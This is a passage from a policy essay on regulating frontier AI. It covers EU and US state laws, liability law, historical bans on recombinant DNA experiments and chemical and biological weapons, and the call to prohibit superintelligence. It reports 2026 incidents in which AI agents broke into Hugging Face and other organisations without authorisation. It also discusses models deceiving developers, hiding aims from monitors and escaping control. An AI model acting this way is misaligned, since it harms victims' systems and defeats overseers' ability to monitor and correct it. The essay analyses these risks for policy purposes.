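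The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. It covers "serious incidents", which the Act defines largely by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody may not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the uncertain scope of the duty may partly explain this.

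Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed reports but that she still lacked the overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A law that can punish a company for hiding an incident is much less useful when the company hasn't noticed it.

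Staffing also constrains the AI Office. Only about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a developer used. They also want the Commission to be ready to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

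### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing. It is a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have made developers liable for some harms. New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

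Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three laws nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement, except that Illinois requires independent audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
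| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework, follow it and update it yearly; send the state quarterly risk summaries | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| **Independent audits** | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties, on a similar pattern |
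| **Can the state stop a model?** | No | No | No |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Signed mid-2026 |

The laws target catastrophic risks. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring about 50 or more people, or of causing over a billion dollars of damage. The harm must arise in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

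The most useful part of SB 53 is probably its requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes breaking a promise in the framework a breach of the law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. However, each company still writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

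The law also covers some of what the EU's research exemption leaves out, since the quarterly summaries deal with risks from a developer's internal use of its models. But its duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. If a model deceives its developer, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require it to report the attack.

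The penalties are small relative to revenue: a million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in 500 million dollars a year, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

SB 53 gives limited protection to staff who report risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The law mainly protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks, when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. External evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law may not help researchers who are fired over what they told METR.

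### SB 53 after a year

The clearest result of California's SB 53 so far is that other states have passed similar laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules, and waiting may leave people unprotected, so California first requires developers to show how they manage risk and lets officials check.

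The public has not seen much of that evidence. The state emergency office, which receives the incident reports, does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Singer and colleagues themselves say California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. One of the report's writers has since joined the emergency office and another has joined Anthropic, so they know the subject well but are not entirely independent.

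California began to address independent checking in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent bodies to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of the sponsors as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". The White House accord has no independence standards for its auditors.

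### Negligence, defective products and computer crime

General law has one advantage over all these statutes: it needs no definition of a frontier model. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the difficulty of writing one. If the definition is too broad, the rules burden fairly harmless models, and if it is too narrow, they miss dangerous ones. Under negligence law, a company of any size must take reasonable care, whatever its model cost to train.

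Hugging Face would have a plausible negligence claim against OpenAI. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused it a loss. It could cite OpenAI's admission that early signals could have triggered a faster response. The type of loss might be the biggest obstacle, because many American courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

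Product liability is stricter, since even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for the harm its defective product causes. But OpenAI was running these agents in its own tests and had not sold them to anyone, so a court might well find that there was no product. In Europe, a revised directive that treats software as a product is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, but only individuals, not companies, can claim under it.

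Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime, but computer-misuse law is written for human intruders who meant to do it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally gain access without authorisation. An AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. The Act also bars civil suits under it for negligently designed software.

The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout objects that too many people treat OpenAI's lack of intent as settling the matter. "That’s what people who don’t want to be held responsible often say," she remarks in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Her point is fair about responsibility in general, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. Proving it would be easier if a company kept running the same agents in the same way after it learned of an attack.

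Government agencies can also bring cases. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A developer that publishes a safety framework and ignores it may be deceiving its customers, so state laws that make companies publish more also give the FTC more to check. But the ban also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise less. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the attacks on Hugging Face, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

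In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which are trade law, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) adds that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government can therefore stop a model under existing law, but outsiders cannot tell what a company must show to satisfy officials or predict whether they will use this power next time.

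### One breach and one catastrophe

Shavell's four factors help explain why general law might be enough for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The same factors lead to nearly opposite conclusions about a catastrophe in which a developer permanently loses control of a system.

| Shavell's factor | The attack on Hugging Face | A loss-of-control catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | OpenAI, which ran the agents and had seen the outage | Perhaps nobody, if the model hides what it can do |
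| Could the developer pay? | Almost certainly | No |
| Might it escape suit? | Hardly, where the victim noticed; easily, where the victim did not | Yes, if the courts or the company no longer function |
| What does each system cost to run? | A few lawsuits may cost less than permanent inspection | Even expensive inspection is cheap compared with the harm |

The third factor is the weak point in the breach, because some of the organisations OpenAI later notified might never have found out otherwise. As a hypothetical example, suppose a series of break-ins does $20 million of harm, and victims with 40% of the losses discover who was responsible. The developer then pays $8 million, which gives it too little reason to be careful.

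Courts could in principle fix this by multiplying the damages by 2.5. The victims who sue would then receive 20 million in total, and the developer would again bear the full cost of its carelessness. American courts usually award extra damages only for conduct worse than negligence. A legislature could change that, or get a similar result by requiring developers to report every break-in to the victim.

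Multiplying the damages would not add to deterrence in the case of a catastrophe. The developer in the earlier example would lose the 100 billion dollars it is worth whether the court ordered it to pay 10 trillion or 25 trillion.

### Would it be enough to enforce existing law?

Some officials rely heavily on existing law. In an October interview summarised by MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws. He said companies that think they are releasing products they cannot control should take their duties under those laws seriously. He also discussed outside audits that the government could verify, so he did not claim that lawsuits alone would be enough. He opposed a broad slowdown in development, arguing that other countries would continue.

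Adam Thierer, who called the federal review of models a licensing regime in disguise, attacks the newer laws too. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he told Congress to set a national policy and stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. He testified before the break-ins of 2026, but his worry about fifty sets of state rules still applies. It is less pressing because the states have mostly copied one another so far.

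Critics reply that existing law arrives late, and the Los Angeles Times column gives examples from American history. Doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the federal government began overseeing its cause only in 1969. The column's best example is hydraulic mining, in which miners blasted away hillsides with jets of water in search of gold. A court order effectively ended the practice in California in 1884, after it had devastated the Sacramento Valley.

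In that example, a court shut down a whole industry's method without needing a mining statute, so general law can produce something close to a ban. But the judge had evidence that mining had already ruined a valley. A plaintiff who asked a court to stop a training run would have only a forecast of harm, which the developer's expert witnesses would dispute.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object more broadly to relying on laws written for other purposes. They compare it to a programmer's hasty patches, which save time now but make later changes harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency that can require safety testing. Their argument is convincing for export controls, which don't require models to be safe, but weaker for negligence law, which courts have applied to new technologies for well over a century.

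Enforcing existing laws and closing the gaps in incident reporting seems reasonable for break-ins, leaks and other harms of that size. Even perfect enforcement of SB 53 would only guarantee that a developer had published its plan and followed it. The AI Act goes further, since the Commission can take a model off the European market. But the developer could keep training the model or running it in-house, and withdrawing it from one market would not stop a copy that had escaped.

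On 18 November, Newsom's office published recommendations that would go further still, letting California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and require independent testing both during and after training. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement. According to Wiblin, the state could do this by limiting how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. Such a cap would restrict development itself, which none of the laws now in force does. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan.

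## Earlier bans: recombinant DNA, biological weapons and chemical weapons

Scientists and governments have restricted the development of dangerous technologies before. In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own recombinant DNA experiments until they could do them more safely. Later in the century, most countries joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and the treaty banning chemical weapons, which took effect in 1997. Only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

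### The experiments that stopped

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the early 1970s they had enzymes that cut DNA and leave "sticky" ends, which attach to other pieces cut the same way. They usually put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies it while multiplying. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread from a laboratory worker to other people.

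In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning such an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the step that involved *E. coli*. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975. The NIH was the main American funder of this research.

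Other laboratories soon had the same ability. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues said that putting other animal DNA into bacteria required careful thought, but they didn't ask anyone to stop.

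The moratorium was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. Berg and his colleagues admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile experiments.

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the moratorium. This account is not conclusive, because Berg and Singer had both helped to lead the effort and nobody was inspecting laboratories. It is plausible, though, because scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, so a secret experiment would have brought little reward.

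### Asilomar and graded containment

About 150 people from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the experiments. Their most useful idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, led a session on it, and by the next morning some of the participants had designed a safer virus on paper. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) expected such organisms to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

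The conference matched the precautions to the estimated risk, at four levels:

- **Minimal risk:** researchers wore laboratory coats, disinfected spills and did not eat or smoke at work.
- **Low risk:** they also stopped sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and used safety cabinets for work that might put droplets in the air.
- **Moderate risk:** the laboratory kept its air pressure low so that air flowed inwards, and researchers used only weakened bacteria and viruses.
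- **High risk:** the laboratory had airlocks, showers and treatment for its waste and exhaust air, and researchers had to have tested the weakened organisms rigorously.

Some experiments stayed off limits even at the highest level of containment, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

On the last morning, Brenner proposed a test vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and nearly everyone agreed. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Watson wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

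The full moratorium lasted seven months. It ended before anyone had good measurements of the risk, because the participants had found a safeguard they could test and strengthen for riskier work. NIH later used such measurements to relax the rules.

### How the rules loosened

In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines stricter than the Asilomar statement. They bound laboratories that NIH ran or funded (NIH 1976). Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily.

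The rules soon proved too strict and too hard to change. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for thirty months. NIH had not written a procedure for revising them. The molecular biologists who drafted them had also consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

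The rules also made it hard to find out whether they were needed, because they forbade some of the experiments that would reveal the danger. NIH got round this by running a risky experiment under tight containment. Its researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. An opponent sued to stop the study, but a court refused to block it in March 1978. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

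The restrictions then came off in stages. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists them:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Revised guidelines take effect, with a procedure for changing them again |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | NIH lowers containment further and simplifies notification |
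| July 1981 | NIH exempts research with K-12 from the guidelines |
| April 1982 | NIH reissues the guidelines, still mandatory for institutions it funds |

In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The hazards turned out to be much smaller than many people had feared. Scientists could not have known that in 1974, so the outcome doesn't make their caution foolish. Asilomar and the guidelines together also seem to have delayed the field only modestly, by two or three years at most according to a later estimate.

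Critics objected that scientists were judging their own field. Berg had chosen the Asilomar participants himself, and almost all of them were researchers. Science for the People sent the conference an open letter, whose signatories included molecular biologists, asking it to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later complained that NIH was regulating the same research it funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH partly answered these complaints by holding public hearings, and in December 1978 the government added 14 members to NIH's advisory committee, six of them from outside biology. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills, including some for a total moratorium, but none passed.

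The moratorium was also easier to keep because industry was small. The Asilomar statement noted that the technique had no practical application yet, and only a few private laboratories used it. Most researchers depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its guidelines without a law. Even so, Fredrickson recalled that by 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists".

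In June 1982 the NIH committee considered forbidding the use of recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. It decided its guidelines didn't need such a rule, because the 1972 convention already prohibited that use. At the time, the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was secretly violating it on a huge scale.

### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban covers even germs that nobody has invented yet, but whether it applies depends on the purpose of the work. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could use the same equipment to grow anthrax for a bomb.

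The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to tell permitted work from prohibited work. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme in the 1970s through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant, but the convention gave it no right to visit. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

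From 1995, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add declarations and visits. Their mandate was to develop measures that were reliable and also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). These aims conflict because inspectors miss more violations when a visit reveals little to them. By July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part were ready to use the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision.

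On 25 July the United States rejected the protocol and the talks collapsed, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would endanger military and business secrets, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). Some countries wanted to go ahead anyway. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the chairman saw no sense in continuing without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

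Mahley had a point about verification, because inspectors who visit declared vaccine plants may never find an undeclared laboratory, and a government can destroy a culture before a visit and regrow it afterwards. Supporters thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between intrusive visits and secrecy. Even limited visits might have helped with Sverdlovsk, since the United States already knew where to look. Some specialists believe the talks would have failed anyway, because other governments were insisting on terms that would have weakened the convention.

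Mahley promised that the United States would develop other approaches. But at a review conference that December, it proposed ending the negotiations altogether. The meeting ended in an uproar, which Brugger describes in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### Chemical weapons: a treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and quantities. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, for purposes like research and protection. Phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, is legal in bulk, but a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it.

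Verification starts with each country declaring its weapons, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to check the declarations and watch governments destroy their stockpiles. They also visit civilian plants routinely, and the plants may protect trade secrets as long as the inspectors can still do their job.

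The last part is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand anywhere on another member's territory, including at places the other country never declared. The accused government can't refuse, though it can negotiate over what the inspectors see. The OPCW's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. In the treaty's first quarter-century, no country made such a request. Governments may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing.

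Inspection of declared stockpiles worked well. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, 72,304 tonnes in total. Eight countries had possessed them, but Russia held roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, almost the entire total. Destruction was slow and expensive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* notes that the United States took 26 years to finish, though it originally had ten. Germany, which had no such weapons, paid more than 350 million euros to help destroy other countries' stocks, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*.

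The convention has worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end their joint investigation. In 2021 the OPCW's members imposed a mild penalty on Syria, suspending its right to vote.

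Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The next year, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence officers, and Russia denied it. The OPCW confirmed the poison's identity, but no routine inspection of a declared site would have found the small amount an assassin needs.

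### Comparing the three bans

| | Recombinant DNA moratorium | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How clearly was the forbidden thing defined?** | Clearly, as two types of experiment | By purpose only | By purpose, with lists and quantities |
| **How visible was the activity?** | Fairly visible, because scientists publish | Hard to tell from legal research | Stockpiles were visible, small amounts were not |
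| **How much did states want it?** | Little at first | The Soviet Union wanted it badly; the United States had given it up | The largest owners were willing to disarm; Syria was not |
| **Who inspected?** | Nobody | Nobody | The OPCW |
| **What ended or enforced the ban?** | Containment ended it | Complaints to the Security Council | Inspection, loss of voting rights and the Security Council |

A precise definition helped the moratorium because biologists could tell whether it covered their own work. But when the journal *Nature* printed the 1974 letter with a word missing, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson took it as a ban on research he had been doing for years. The chemical lists are similarly clear for factory managers, who only have to weigh what they make.

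Visibility helped bans most when the dangerous form of an activity was also the large-scale form. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas, and inspectors can find the factories and depots this requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done much less to stop assassinations, which need very little nerve gas.

The third lesson is that whether a government cheats on a ban depends on what it expects to gain and lose. Suppose a secret weapon is worth 100 to a government while it stays hidden. If the government is caught, the weapon is worth nothing and the government also loses 50. With a 90% chance of keeping the secret, it expects to gain 90 and lose 5, so it cheats. If inspectors cut that chance to 20%, it expects to gain 20 and lose 40, so it complies. A weapon worth only 5 isn't worth hiding even without inspectors, since the expected gain is 4.5 and the expected loss is 5. That may be why the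 United States could renounce biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, since it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

Three cases cannot show how much each of these conditions matters. Inspectors may not fully explain the difference between the two treaties, because the chemical convention came after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States both wanted to be rid of ageing stockpiles. They might have destroyed most of them with less supervision. The biological convention might have failed even with inspectors, because germ laboratories are easier to hide. The moratorium lasted only seven months, so it is weak evidence about a stop that might have to last for years.

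People who want limits on AI often cite these precedents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 to write principles for the field. In its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the institute argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies. Advocates of an AI treaty more often use the chemical convention as a model, though inspectors of AI would need different methods.

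The main objection is that AI has far greater commercial value. Recombinant DNA had no products in 1975, while ChatGPT had a mass market within months of its launch. Governments also expect AI to bring military power. If the prize in the example above were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a government with only a 20% chance of keeping its secret would still expect to gain 200 and lose 40. An AI ban would therefore need much better detection, or much heavier penalties, than the weapons treaties have had.

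The chemical industry was already large and profitable when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, so an industry's commercial value does not rule out inspecting it. American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty. But the treaty left nearly all of their products legal, whereas a ban on frontier AI development would forbid AI companies to build the product they are competing to sell.

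## The call to prohibit superintelligence and the conditions it rests on

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which several AI companies are competing to build. Its signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so.

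Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the Statement's launch on 22 October. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mix of supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote about the Statement soon after the launch. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 71,000 signatures.

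The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, which a system could do much sooner. The signatories don't want to ban AI in general, and many of them praise tools that solve specific problems in medicine or energy.

### The two conditions for lifting the ban

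Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that it puts the burden of proof on developers. But nobody could build superintelligence until they had met that burden, so the Statement does call for a moratorium, which would end when its conditions were met rather than on a set date.

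The Statement doesn't name anyone to decide whether the conditions hold. Suppose 80% of the relevant scientists think a design is controllable and 20% think it would probably kill everyone. On most questions 80% would count as a broad consensus, but it might not be enough here. Scientists also need evidence on which to base a consensus. The biologists at Asilomar could end their moratorium because they had a safeguard they could test.

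A law based on the Statement would therefore have to specify in advance what evidence would lift the ban. It might require that outside teams repeatedly try and fail to make a model hide its aims from its monitors, that the safety method keeps working as models become more capable, and that independent groups get the same results. Otherwise, a few determined sceptics could keep the ban in place indefinitely, or a government in a hurry could end it by appointing a panel that agrees with it.

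Public support is easier to measure, but the result depends heavily on the question. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because people who reject the status quo may want regulation without wanting to stop the race.

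Support was already at a similar level in 2023, when Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported a poll in which 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that in a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, 68% of likely voters said they would support pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence, and 25% were opposed.

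Other polls that autumn found less support. In a Politico survey, 48% of Americans preferred to pause more advanced models and 31% preferred to continue developing them, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The survey also covered five other countries, and support for a pause was between 45% and 51% in all six, according to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (irtafax, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

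These answers are compatible if people dislike both superintelligence and losing to China. They show that a ban could be popular, but a legislator can't learn from them what the public would accept in return for lifting it. They also leave out most of the world's population, which would share the risk.

### The argument for a ban, premise by premise

The case for prohibiting the development of superintelligence depends on five claims: the harm could be irreversible and global, nobody has shown that a safeguard works on superintelligent systems, a warning may come too late, companies cannot stop on their own, and governments can enforce a ban.

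The claim about irreversible harm rests on forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that later swarms could do more damage. Damage on that scale would be terrible, but people could probably rebuild, so the scenario alone doesn't justify treating the harm as permanent.

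Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against this claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that businesses and governments take decades to adopt a powerful technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that defenders can use AI too. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build AI, and they propose better computer security, more incident reporting and many competing systems. In their view, restrictions concentrate the technology in a few hands and leave everyone else unprepared if the restrictions fail.

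The summer's break-ins weaken part of this argument, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. But the victims recovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Resilience is a good answer to harms that leave people able to learn from them. No incident so far can settle the dispute over whether every AI disaster would leave people able to do so.

There is much less disagreement that no proven safeguard exists. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called making superintelligence safe an open research question. In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They also warned that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it.

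In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Their case rests on how developers train models. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims would produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a much more capable system would find better ways to pursue whatever aims it had acquired, and that hardly any of the aims it could acquire would require keeping humans alive.

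Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely if they work carefully enough, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. The complaint is fair, but supporters of a ban have a related difficulty. If nobody may build superintelligence, researchers can test safeguards only on weaker systems, and methods that work on those may fail on stronger ones.

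The worry that warnings will come too late stems mainly from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At double speed, a legislature that took one year to respond to a warning would face models that had made two years of progress at the old rate.

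On the other hand, there have been plenty of warnings in 2026. Agents broke into companies, employees spoke out, and developers paused, which is decent evidence that trouble shows up before catastrophe. But these agents left records that investigators could read, and more capable ones may not. OpenAI also carried on after the outage that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. These are good reasons to give someone the power to stop development before an emergency, though whether to use that power now is a separate decision.

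The claim that companies cannot stop alone has the strongest support, since the companies make it themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI's builders that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic's latest delay is a partial counterexample. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The difficulty of stopping alone is a reason for some binding rule, but a rule much milder than a ban might be enough.

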